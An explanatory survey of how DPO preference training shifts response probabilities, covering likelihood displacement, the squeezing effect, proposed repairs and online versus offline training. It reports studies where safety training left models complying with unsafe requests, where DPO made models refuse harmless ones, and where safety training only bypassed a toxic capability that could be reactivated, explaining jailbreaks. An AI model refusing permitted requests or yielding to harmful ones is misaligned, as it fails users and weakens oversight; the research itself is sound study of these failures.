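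Displacement is harmful when the chosen and rejected words have similar meanings. Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, interactions between many examples or tokens, or the initial fine-tuning. This experiment used only one example with one token per response, and the results were similar without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the model's last layer, which has a vector, or list of numbers, for each word in the vocabulary. The model's hidden representation of the text so far is a list of the same length. To score a word, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. One DPO step moves the hidden representation in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. The words whose vectors point in that direction gain most, and the chosen word may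 not be among them.

A made-up example with two numbers per word shows how this can happen. The first number measures how negative a word is and the second how casual, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, 0) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), which is less negative and more casual. A training step equal to this difference changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +3. If the three words started at 60, 20 and 20 percent, they end at about 5, 0.2 and 95 percent. "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the model almost always outputs "Yes".

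For longer responses, the analysis leads to a measure of how similar a pair looks to the model, which Razin and colleagues call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let c be the sum of the hidden representations along the chosen response and r the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

c · r − c · c

A high score means that the rejected response's total extends far in the direction of the chosen response's total. Long rejected responses tend to score high for this reason, so the researchers also use a version that corrects for length.

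To test the score, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs, each with a different level of similarity. The higher a group's CHES score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, though in groups with low scores it rose. Two other measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of the final hidden representations, did not predict displacement.

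### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

The most worrying result comes from an attempt at safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench collection. A judge model labeled each response as refusing or complying, and refusals were preferred. When both responses refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one.

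| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and refusals fell by similar amounts on new prompts. Since the models already refused so often, more than 70 percent of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO made one refusal less likely relative to the other, much as it had with "Never" and "No", and some of the probability went to harmful answers. Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs with two harmful answers.

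Labeling errors did not cause the problem, since a judge who prefers one polite refusal to another has made no mistake. The model also generated the pairs itself, so they were typical of its output. However, the experiment used narrow data and fairly small models. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there.

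### What happens when training suppresses an unlikely response

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) offer a complementary explanation by calculating how one training step on one response changes the probability of every other response. Raising the probability of a response also slightly raises the probability of similar ones. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely response has a stranger side effect, which they call the squeezing effect.

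A language model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each word's probability proportional to e raised to its score. A training step that lowers one word's probability reduces that word's score and raises each other word's score in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of the other words gains most. The table shows the effect of one large step that lowers the probability of word D.

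| Next word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% |
| B | 20% | 14% |
| C | 9% | 6% |
| D (rejected) | 1% | 0.2% |

D's probability was below 1% to begin with, so nearly all of the ten percentage points A gained came from B and C. If C were part of a good response, a step meant to lower D's probability would reduce C's by a third.

DPO also pushes the chosen response up. If both responses were single words after the same prompt, and the model could adjust each word's score separately, the side effects of the two pushes would cancel and the chosen word would always gain. But real models share hidden representations between words, which is how "Yes" could gain in the experiment with "No" and "Never". In longer responses, once the two diverge, the pushes also act on words that follow different text, so their side effects no longer cancel.

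Ren and Sutherland trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probability of many kinds of response, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected ones. All of these became less likely during DPO. The researchers also tracked the sequence formed by taking the model's most likely next token at each point in the chosen response. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a larger and faster rise than ordinary fine-tuning had produced for the chosen responses. The probability had therefore moved to what the model already favored, whether or not judges would like it. This might explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training, though many developers use fewer than eight passes.

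This account predicts the most trouble when the rejected response is very unlikely under the policy, as it often is when another model wrote it. *3D-Properties*, by Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), tests a similar prediction. The paper starts from how sensitive DPO's loss is to each response's probability. The loss is more sensitive to the rejected response than to the chosen one by a factor of

π(chosen|x) / π(rejected|x)

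If the chosen response has a probability of 10 percent and the rejected one 0.1 percent, DPO pushes the rejected response down 100 times as strongly as it pushes the chosen one up. This ratio grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually comes to only suppress rejected responses. Part of this imbalance comes from measuring the pushes in plain probabilities. In log-probabilities, they are equally strong, and both weaken as the gap between the two responses grows.

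They also argue that fitting a separate reward model avoids the problem because it pushes the two scores equally hard. A simpler reason is that reward scores do not have to add up to 100 percent, so lowering one does not force another to rise.

Their experiments support the prediction about unlikely responses, at least for the smaller of two models. They trained Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems and measured the share of answers that received full marks from GPT-4. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 32.2 to 37.1 percent after training on pairs in which it had written both responses, and fell to 26.8 percent when it had written neither. Rejected responses lost probability most slowly in the first case. The 33-billion-parameter model improved in both cases, from 44.5 percent to 47.5 and 46.6 percent respectively. The outside responses also differed in style and quality,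 so their low probability may not be the only cause of the weaker results.

The squeezing effect can also occur outside DPO. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes it to an unregulated push against rejected responses rather than an inherent flaw in preference training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples new responses at every step. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of responses that score badly, so it can have the same side effect. But if a bad response gains probability this way, the policy will start to produce it, and the reward model can then penalize it.

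### The case for expecting the fall

Rafailov and colleagues argue that it is normal for the likelihood of the chosen responses to fall during DPO. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on these responses first, so they are roughly what the reference model would write. The average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the reference model's own responses is the negative of a KL divergence, so it starts at zero and becomes negative as the policy changes.

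For example, suppose the reference model gives each of four good responses a probability of 25 percent, and all four appear in the data as chosen responses. If the policy raises the best one to 70 percent and lowers each of the others to 10 percent, the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls by 0.43, even though the policy has improved.

In the researchers' experiments on Reddit summaries, win rates first rose as the chosen responses became less likely, and fell only later. They conclude that the fall in likelihood is not necessarily a problem and is even necessary for improvement. The first claim is convincing, but the second goes further than the evidence, because everything else about the policy changed in the same runs. The argument also concerns averages over many responses, so it doesn't explain why a model trained on one prompt to say "No" should start saying "Yes".

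*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, by Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), helps to explain how quality can rise while likelihood falls. They compared the probability of each token before and after DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop in each response was typically about 10, which makes that token about 22,000 times less likely. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one such token can make the whole response far less likely even when the other tokens' probabilities barely change.

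Their results also count against the claim that the fall is necessary. They modified DPO so that the chosen responses stayed about as likely as before, and the Llama model's win rate rose further than it had with ordinary DPO.

### Repairs and their costs

Researchers have proposed many ways to limit displacement. Some hold the probabilities in place directly, and others change which pairs the model learns from or how strongly it learns from them.

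| Repair | What it does | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning term | Adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response | Pulls the policy toward copying the data |
| DPO-Positive | Penalizes a chosen response that falls below its starting probability | Can also hold back improvement |
| CHES filtering | Removes pairs that look similar to the model | Discards most of the data in some cases |
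| Fine-tuning on both responses first | Makes rejected responses more likely before DPO begins | Teaches the model responses that judges disliked |
| Flex-DPO | Weakens the push against rejected responses | Becomes ordinary fine-tuning if the push is too weak |
| N-DPO | Keeps the pair's combined per-token probability near its starting value | Adds a setting to tune |
| ComPO | Learns from similar pairs by trial and error | Needs far more computation |
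| Suan | Keeps each response near its starting probability | Limits how far preferences can change the model |

DPO-Positive, which Pal and co-authors proposed in 2024, subtracts a multiple of max( 0, log( π_ref(chosen|x) / π(chosen|x) ) ) from the gap in DPO's loss. This term penalizes the model only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was at the start of training. It does not control where probability removed from the rejected response goes.

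N-DPO, the method of Im and colleagues, aims to keep that probability within the pair. It measures each response by its typical probability per token, p, and adds the penalty

λ · [ log( ( p(chosen) + p(rejected) ) / ( p_ref(chosen) + p_ref(rejected) ) ) ]²

where λ sets the strength. If the rejected response loses as much as the chosen one gains, the penalty is zero. If both fall, the penalty grows, and its gradient acts mainly on the least likely tokens, including the few that cause most of the displacement. Because it uses per-token averages, the penalty controls the pair's actual total only roughly.

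Im and colleagues compared four of these options on the UltraFeedback pairs. Each cell shows the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, followed in brackets by the average change, in points, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% (−2.8) | 21.7% (−3.3) | 9.0% (−1.6) |
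| N-DPO | 25.5% (−1.0) | 25.0% (+3.0) | 9.9% (+0.7) |
| DPO with a fine-tuning term | 20.1% (+3.9) | 4.1% (+0.5) | 2.7% (−4.9) |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% (+0.8) | 15.9% (+1.4) | 4.4% (+1.3) |

DPO-Positive preserved general ability but did not improve the win rate on any model. The fine-tuning term did badly on Llama, perhaps because the chosen responses in UltraFeedback are worse than what that model can already write. N-DPO had the best win rate on all three models. These results come from the group that designed N-DPO, and they cover helpfulness and general ability but not whether a model keeps refusing unsafe requests.

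Filtering the training pairs has the best evidence as a way to prevent refusal rates from falling. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15 percent gave similar results, but when they kept more, DPO lowered the rate again. Adding a fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. DPO caused no displacement on a separate set of human-labeled responses from many different models, so collecting more distinct pairs is an alternative to discarding most of the data.

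Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, try to use the pairs that a filter would discard. They first run DPO on pairs whose two responses differ by more than 3 in log-probability under the reference model. For the remaining pairs, their method, ComPO, makes 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the model's output layer at each step. It checks whether each change makes the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, then combines the results into one update. A change that makes both less likely counts as a failure, even though it could reduce DPO's loss.

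The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.7% | 24.1% | 4.1% | 32.6% |
| DPO without the similar pairs | 9.4% | 23.9% | 4.3% | 32.9% |
| The same, followed by ComPO | 11.7% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 35.8% |

Filtering alone made almost no difference here, perhaps because a small difference in log-probability predicts displacement less well than the CHES score does, or because displacement does less harm on general instructions. ComPO added one to three points, but on Arena-Hard it lowered the Mistral instruct model's win rate from 14.4 to 10.5 percent. All the ComPO runs used 30 GPUs with 46 gigabytes of memory each, so the method loses some of the simplicity that made DPO attractive. Its convergence proof assumes that a single smooth objective agrees with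 every comparison between two versions of the model, and the proof covers a more exact procedure than the one Chen and colleagues ran.

The squeezing effect suggests two other repairs. In one, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on both chosen and rejected responses before DPO, to make the rejected ones more likely. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on chosen responses. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 percent of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 percent with Claude. This approach would be risky for safety training, where the rejected responses may contain harmful instructions.

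Flex-DPO, from Yan and colleagues, uses a smaller β for the rejected response than for the chosen one. In a test on writing poems with strict formal rules, the chosen response's β was fixed at 0.1, and performance no longer improved consistently once the rejected response's β fell below about 0.08.

The most recent of these methods, Cherednichenko and Klypa's *Suan* (2026), penalizes each response separately for moving away from its reference probability in either direction. It therefore penalizes two responses that both become less likely, even if the gap between them is right. On safety data, DPO made models resistant to harmful requests, but they also refused more harmless ones and gave worse answers. IPO kept the answers useful but made the models only slightly safer. Suan came close to DPO's safety without these drawbacks. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan's settings but used default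 settings for the other methods, which may have widened Suan's advantage.

DPO made models refuse too much in this study and too little in the one by Razin and colleagues. The preference data may explain the difference. Pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer give DPO a clear direction, while pairs of two refusals do not.

### What DPO leaves inside the model

Even when training moves probability to the responses developers want, the model may keep the ability to produce the ones they trained it to avoid. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small language model, less toxic, then examined whether it had kept the ability to produce toxic text.

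The researchers first located toxicity in the original model. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations of online comments, and it told toxic from non-toxic comments with 94 percent accuracy. They then searched the model's weights for vectors pointing in the same direction as the classifier. Many of these vectors made insults and swear words more likely whenever the text activated them. Subtracting one such vector as the model wrote reduced its average toxicity score from 0.45 to about 0.3.

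DPO training on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations lowered the score to 0.21, with little loss of fluency. Yet the toxic vectors and every other part of the model were practically unchanged. Many tiny changes across the layers together shifted the model's internal representations, so the text activated the toxic vectors less often. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the capability instead of removing it. They could undo the training by making the vectors easier to activate again.

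This gives one explanation for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. If training only steers the model away from a harmful capability, an unusual prompt may steer it back. GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards, and toxic language is easier to locate than the knowledge needed to write malware, so the mechanism in large models may be more complicated. But Cherednichenko and Klypa describe open-weight models aligned with published methods as still highly vulnerable to jailbreaks.

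Lee and colleagues did not compare DPO with PPO, but there is little reason to expect that PPO would remove the capability. With finite rewards, RLHF's best policy can make a harmful response very unlikely but not impossible. Both methods also penalize drift, which favors small changes to a model that already has the capability.

A related limitation is misgeneralization, in which a model behaves well on its training prompts and badly on new ones. Casper and colleagues list this among the fundamental problems of RLHF, because even correct rewards in training do not determine how a policy will behave on other prompts. DPO has the same limitation, because a model can rank every training pair correctly and still respond badly to unfamiliar prompts. Displacement can cause failures even on the training prompts, as it did when Llama-3-8B-Instruct stopped refusing requests it had just been trained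 to refuse.

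## Sampling from the model during training

PPO trains on responses that the policy has just written, while DPO never does. DPO does worse than RLHF in most direct comparisons, even though the reward model that scores PPO's responses learned from the same preference pairs that DPO uses and so contains no further information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is puzzling using the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. Fitting a reward model can only lose some of the information in the labels, and sampling from the policy cannot create any. By this reasoning, DPO should do at least as well as RLHF.

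Papers reporting experiments on this question use "online" and "on-policy" loosely. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two terms. Training is online if new responses keep arriving while it runs, and on-policy if the current model wrote the responses used for training. A dataset that the starting model wrote in advance is offline, but it is also on-policy at the first training step and becomes less so as the model changes.

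### The same loss with and without fresh samples

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training, using IPO's loss for both. They chose IPO over PPO because PPO needs fresh samples and has no obvious offline version. Their four datasets were OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's separate sets of helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, and votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers.

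Tang and colleagues used a large model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues did in their study of over-optimization. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the original labels and used it to relabel every pair. A preference model, unlike a reward model, takes both responses as input together and estimates the probability that one is better. They trained the offline policy, which had 770 million parameters, directly on the relabeled pairs. For the online policy, they first fitted a 770-million-parameter "proxy" preference model to the same pairs. At each step, the policy generated two responses to each prompt, the proxy selected the better one, and the policy was trained on the result.

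The golden model also evaluated the policies by comparing each one's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a demanding baseline, a fixed policy trained online against the golden model itself.

The online and offline policies both improved and then got worse as they moved away from the starting model. At the same KL divergence, the online policy generally won more comparisons, and it peaked higher on all four datasets, most clearly for summaries and helpfulness. Poor tuning of the offline method probably doesn't explain the gap, since Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths offline but only one configuration online. However, the prompts came from the training data, so the results don't show how either policy handles new ones.

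### Five explanations for the gap

An online policy trains on many responses that the original dataset lacks, about 128,000 pairs over 4,000 steps. To test whether this wider range of data explains the gap, Tang and colleagues saved all those pairs with the proxy's labels. A second policy trained on them in the original order repeated the online run almost exactly, as expected, because it received the same updates. When the researchers shuffled the pairs, the policy did little better than one trained on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where its results were much closer to the online policy's. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did not reduce performance on any task.

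The same pairs can therefore produce a good policy in one order and a mediocre one in another. In the original order, the policy trains on each pair when it is likely to write similar responses. When the pairs are shuffled, it may train on responses that it would not yet write or would no longer write.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the original responses were too poor to learn from by having the finished online policy write both responses in every pair and the golden model label them. An offline policy trained on these much better responses barely improved on the starting model. This contradicts the usual derivation of IPO, in which the best policy improves on whatever model wrote the data. The derivation assumes the data include every possible response, but a strong policy's responses cover only a small part of that range.

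Pairs worked better when the starting model had written at least one of the responses. Pairs from two later stages of the online run did not, although one response was usually much better than the other. For these small models, how close the responses were to what the policy already writes mattered more than their quality or the contrast between them. This appears to conflict with delta learning, in which Geng and colleagues improved a model with pairs from two other models, but their model was ten times as large and learned from a different kind of contrast.

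The third explanation is that the proxy ranks pairs more accurately than offline policies do. The proxy reached about 70 to 90 percent accuracy on its training data, while offline policies, used as rankers through their implicit rewards, peaked at about 70 percent. The proxy was also more accurate on responses generated by the online policy. This would explain the gap if policies that ranked more accurately also generated better responses, but Tang and colleagues found almost no relation between an offline policy's accuracy and its win rate. The online policies generated the best responses even though they ranked the original pairs no better than chance.

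The result is less surprising given that offline training uses the same pairs repeatedly, and likelihood displacement lets the policy learn to separate them without writing better responses. The chosen responses lost probability under both kinds of training, more so offline. Online training doesn't repeat a pair enough for the policy to become good at ranking it, but each step raises or lowers the probability of a response the policy itself wrote.

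Tang and colleagues also tried a loss that fine-tunes the policy on only the better response in each pair. Online training still did better on summaries and helpfulness, though not on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, shuffling the saved online data made little difference, so the wider range of responses explained most of the gap. Order seems to matter mainly when training also makes the worse responses less likely. The squeezing effect may explain this, since shuffled data contain many responses that are already unlikely under the policy.

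Finally, the researchers increased the policy's size to 3 billion and then 11 billion parameters while keeping the proxy at 770 million. On two of the three tasks, the best policies trained on shuffled online data came much closer to the online policies as size increased. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly, and the trend was too weak to show whether it would catch up fully.

Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is essential, but they don't conclude that DPO or IPO must do worse. An offline method becomes an online one if developers keep updating the dataset with the current model's responses.

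### Coverage and the responses a policy could give

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason for the gap. A method can learn the reward accurately on average over the reference model's responses but still be inaccurate on responses that model rarely writes, and the trained policy may write those often.

Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of about 50 percent to each of two good responses and one in a million to a third, bad response. The good responses have equal rewards, and β is 0.1. If DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.05 points for both good responses, this tiny error multiplies their probabilities by e^(−0.05/0.1), or 0.61. The remaining 39 percent can go to the bad response. Its implicit reward is then far too high, but the average error hardly changes because the reference model almost never produces that response.

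For RLHF to reach the same policy, its reward model would have to score the bad response about 1.3 points above the good ones. If developers clip the scores to a range one point wide, the bad response's probability can never exceed about 2 percent. This argument requires a much smaller error in the learned reward than Xu and colleagues' theorem about three responses, so it shows that DPO can fail even when it has learned the data well.

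The general results use a number C, the largest value of

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

over all prompts, all responses and a given set of policies. Let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. Apart from constants, the shortfall of each method from the best policy is at most

- C_global · √ε for DPO, where the set contains every policy the model could represent
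- C_local · √ε for RLHF, where it contains only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model

In the example, C_global is a million if the model can represent a policy that always gives the third response. Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need this global condition. If it fails completely because the reference model never gives some response, a policy can meet the accuracy requirement and still have infinite KL divergence from the reference model.

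RLHF avoids this failure because PPO applies the KL penalty to responses the policy generates. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β, so the analysis only needs to consider policies within that distance. This argument requires bounded scores, since a reward model that could give unseen responses unlimited scores would fail just as DPO does. Song and colleagues argue that the bound is realistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, whereas DPO has no separate score to clip. Even with the bound, C_local is not always small, for the same reason that led Huang and colleagues to strengthen the KL penalty.

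Training can make a good response that is missing from the data more likely if it shares features with responses that are present. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, the best of three responses is missing, and the middle one is an even mixture of the best and the worst. If the middle response beats the worst in every comparison, training strengthens the feature that distinguishes them, and the best response has the most of that feature. If the three start out equally likely, the best might end at 67 percent, the middle at 24 and the worst at 9, so the chosen response loses probability to a better one.

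If uncontrolled drift is the main problem, fresh samples should help even when nobody labels them. Song and colleagues built hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) on this idea. It keeps DPO's loss on the fixed pairs and samples extra responses from the current policy, which it uses only to measure and penalize the KL divergence. They tested it by training two Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

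| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO had a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of 30.7 percent, compared with 28.4 percent for DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, DPO lowered the original model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

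But HyPO still won fewer comparisons than PPO on the summaries, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Better control of drift recovers part of the gap, and the rest may come from scoring the new responses. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the data, a policy trained on all the online responses still fell behind, so adding those particular responses to a fixed dataset is not enough. This doesn't refute the coverage theory, because even 128,000 pairs are a tiny share of what a policy could write, and C_global stays huge.

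### When judging is easier than writing

By contrast, Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and direct training on the preference pairs produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and training reaches the optimum. If training uses a reference model, the policy must also be able to represent that optimum. The result holds regardless of how many pairs there are or what they cover. They then look for the assumption that fails in practice.

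Their experiments again used Reddit summaries and Pythia models. They trained every policy with DPO's loss to rule out differences between PPO and DPO. They also trained a reward model on the same human-labeled pairs, starting from the same checkpoint and adding one layer to produce the score. In their "online DPO", the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a new preference pair. Training on the new pairs produced a clearly better policy than training on the human-labeled pairs for the same number of steps. A round of online DPO after ordinary DPO also improved the policy further, without new human labels.

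Several familiar explanations did poorly in follow-up tests:

- If the extra samples merely made optimization easier, more of them should help. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the win rate.
- If reward models benefited from more varied data, the advantage should disappear with uniform data. The extra round still improved on DPO when a single model had written all the training responses.
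- Weaker control of drift could not be the whole cause, because both policies used the same penalty.

The separate reward model ranked pairs better than DPO's implicit reward, as Lin and colleagues had found. But it was better even on new pairs from the same source as the training data, so poor generalization to unfamiliar text did not fully explain the difference.

Swamy and colleagues propose a generation-verification gap, meaning that for many tasks, such as sudoku, checking an answer is simpler than producing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, so a reward model may learn to judge summaries well from far fewer examples than a policy needs to learn to write them well. RLHF then needs to consider only policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. Shi and colleagues make a similar argument for one artificial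 task with their sparse-feature theorem.

Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that summaries are easy to judge. They also predicted that the advantage of online methods would disappear wherever judging is no easier than writing.

They tested it on two tasks. The first asked for summaries of only two words, which made writing a summary about as easy as judging one. Online DPO improved on ordinary DPO by about 1 percentage point at most. The second task kept full summaries but rewarded them by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear, in order, in one particular human-written summary. A judge would need to know that human-written summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. On this task, the online round brought no improvement, while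 another pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly.

These are the best tests of the idea so far, but other explanations also fit their results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so the preference pairs cover them much better, and coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model without access to the human summary cannot predict the score well, so new labels from such a model would not help under any theory.

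The theory also predicts that enough human labels should close the gap. In the summary experiments, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points across different shares of the dataset. Swamy and colleagues reply that the full dataset may be far too small, which is possible but makes the prediction hard to test. Razin and colleagues' route-finding experiment also showed that a policy can learn to judge answers through its probabilities without learning to write good ones.

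### PPO, GRPO and online DPO compared

The debate began with comparisons of PPO and DPO. In 2024, Xu and colleagues asked why DPO led academic benchmarks while the most successful chatbots used PPO. Part of the answer was that researchers had not been running PPO well. It did much better with large batches, a reference model that slowly follows the policy, and advantage normalization, which rescales the scores for how much better a response did than expected. With these changes, PPO beat DPO in every experiment, from dialogue to programming.

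Xu and colleagues' 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4 percent of the competitive programming problems in CodeContest when it could submit 10 of 1,000 attempts. AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters, had solved 16.4 percent. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show how much PPO contributed. Xu and colleagues also found that DPO improved when its training pairs were closer to what the model itself writes, so some of PPO's lead over DPO may have come from the data it trained on.

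Switching from DPO to PPO adds a separate reward model, samples generated during training and often more prompts, and it also changes the update rule. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) was an early attempt to separate the effects of these changes. It compared the two algorithms across many preference datasets and varied PPO's reward models and training prompts.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of sample freshness in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on its own responses, which were generated by a separate copy of the model, and varied how often they updated that copy to the latest trained weights. In offline training they never updated it, so the original model wrote every response. In fully online training they updated it after every step, and in "semi-online" training after every 5, 10 or 100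 steps. They also ran GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

The word "online" thus covers quite different procedures in the three studies.

| Study | Responses in offline training | Responses in online training |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Already in the dataset | New pairs from the current policy at every step |
| Swamy and colleagues | Already in the dataset | Pairs from the policy at the start of each round |
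| Lanchantin and colleagues | Pairs from the starting model | New pairs from the current policy every step |

Swamy and colleagues use "online" for something close to what Lanchantin and colleagues call "offline." Swamy and colleagues' results therefore concern the benefit of replacing other people's responses with the model's own and having a reward model label them, while Lanchantin and colleagues' results concern the benefit of renewing the samples as the model changes.

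Lanchantin and colleagues used mathematics problems and ordinary user requests. For the mathematics problems, a program compared each final answer with the known one, and each pair consisted of one correct and one incorrect answer. For the user requests, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and each pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge.

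| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | not run |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | not run | not run | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% |

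Offline DPO gained about half as much as online DPO on Math500 and AlpacaEval 2. Both learned from the model's own responses and used the same judge, so the other half of online DPO's gain must have come from sampling new responses during training. GRPO did no better than online DPO, which suggests that PPO's earlier lead over DPO came more from this sampling than from its update rule.

The renewal does not have to be frequent. On mathematics, the model that received new weights every 100 steps did as well as the fully online one, within the margin of error. This is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling is harmless. Less frequent renewal is also useful in practice because many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for each update.

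The mathematics experiments also show one way old samples become less useful. A problem yields a pair only if the model solves it on some attempts and fails on others. As the model improves, it reliably solves many of the problems that yielded pairs early in training, while problems that were once too hard begin to yield them. A fixed dataset still contains the early pairs but lacks any from these harder problems.

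The information argument does not apply to these experiments in the same way. A program that checks each new response against the correct answer adds information every time, and the reward model was trained on other people's data. The puzzle that Swamy and colleagues describe arises only when the judge was trained on the same labels as the policy.

### Research agents trained offline

Collecting fresh samples is slow and expensive when a model has to act in the world before anyone can judge its output. A research agent, for example, searches the web, reads pages and revises its plan many times before it answers. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO. Fifty training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Bursts of searches also risked exceeding the limits of outside services.

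OffSeeker, another 8-billion-parameter agent, was built without online training. It started as Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 33,000 records of successful research by stronger models. The fine-tuned agent attempted each task several times, and a language model scored the attempts. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gave up to four preference pairs per task and about 21,000 in all. The agent then trained on these pairs with DPO.

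The table compares OffSeeker with WebExplorer, an agent of the same size trained with reinforcement learning. The tasks range from web research in English and Chinese to difficult academic questions.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker before DPO | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
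| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent leads on three benchmarks, so Zhou and colleagues have good grounds to say that a strong small agent does not need online reinforcement learning. But DPO added only 1 to 4 points, and most of OffSeeker's ability came from imitating stronger models, which works only while such models exist.

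Their comparison also includes agents trained online with reinforcement learning. This training raised the score of WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp and from 66.0 to 74.1 on GAIA. For the smaller DeepDive-9B, it lowered the Chinese BrowseComp score from 15.7 to 15.1 and raised the English score from 5.6 to 6.3. The benefit evidently depends heavily on the model and the details of training.

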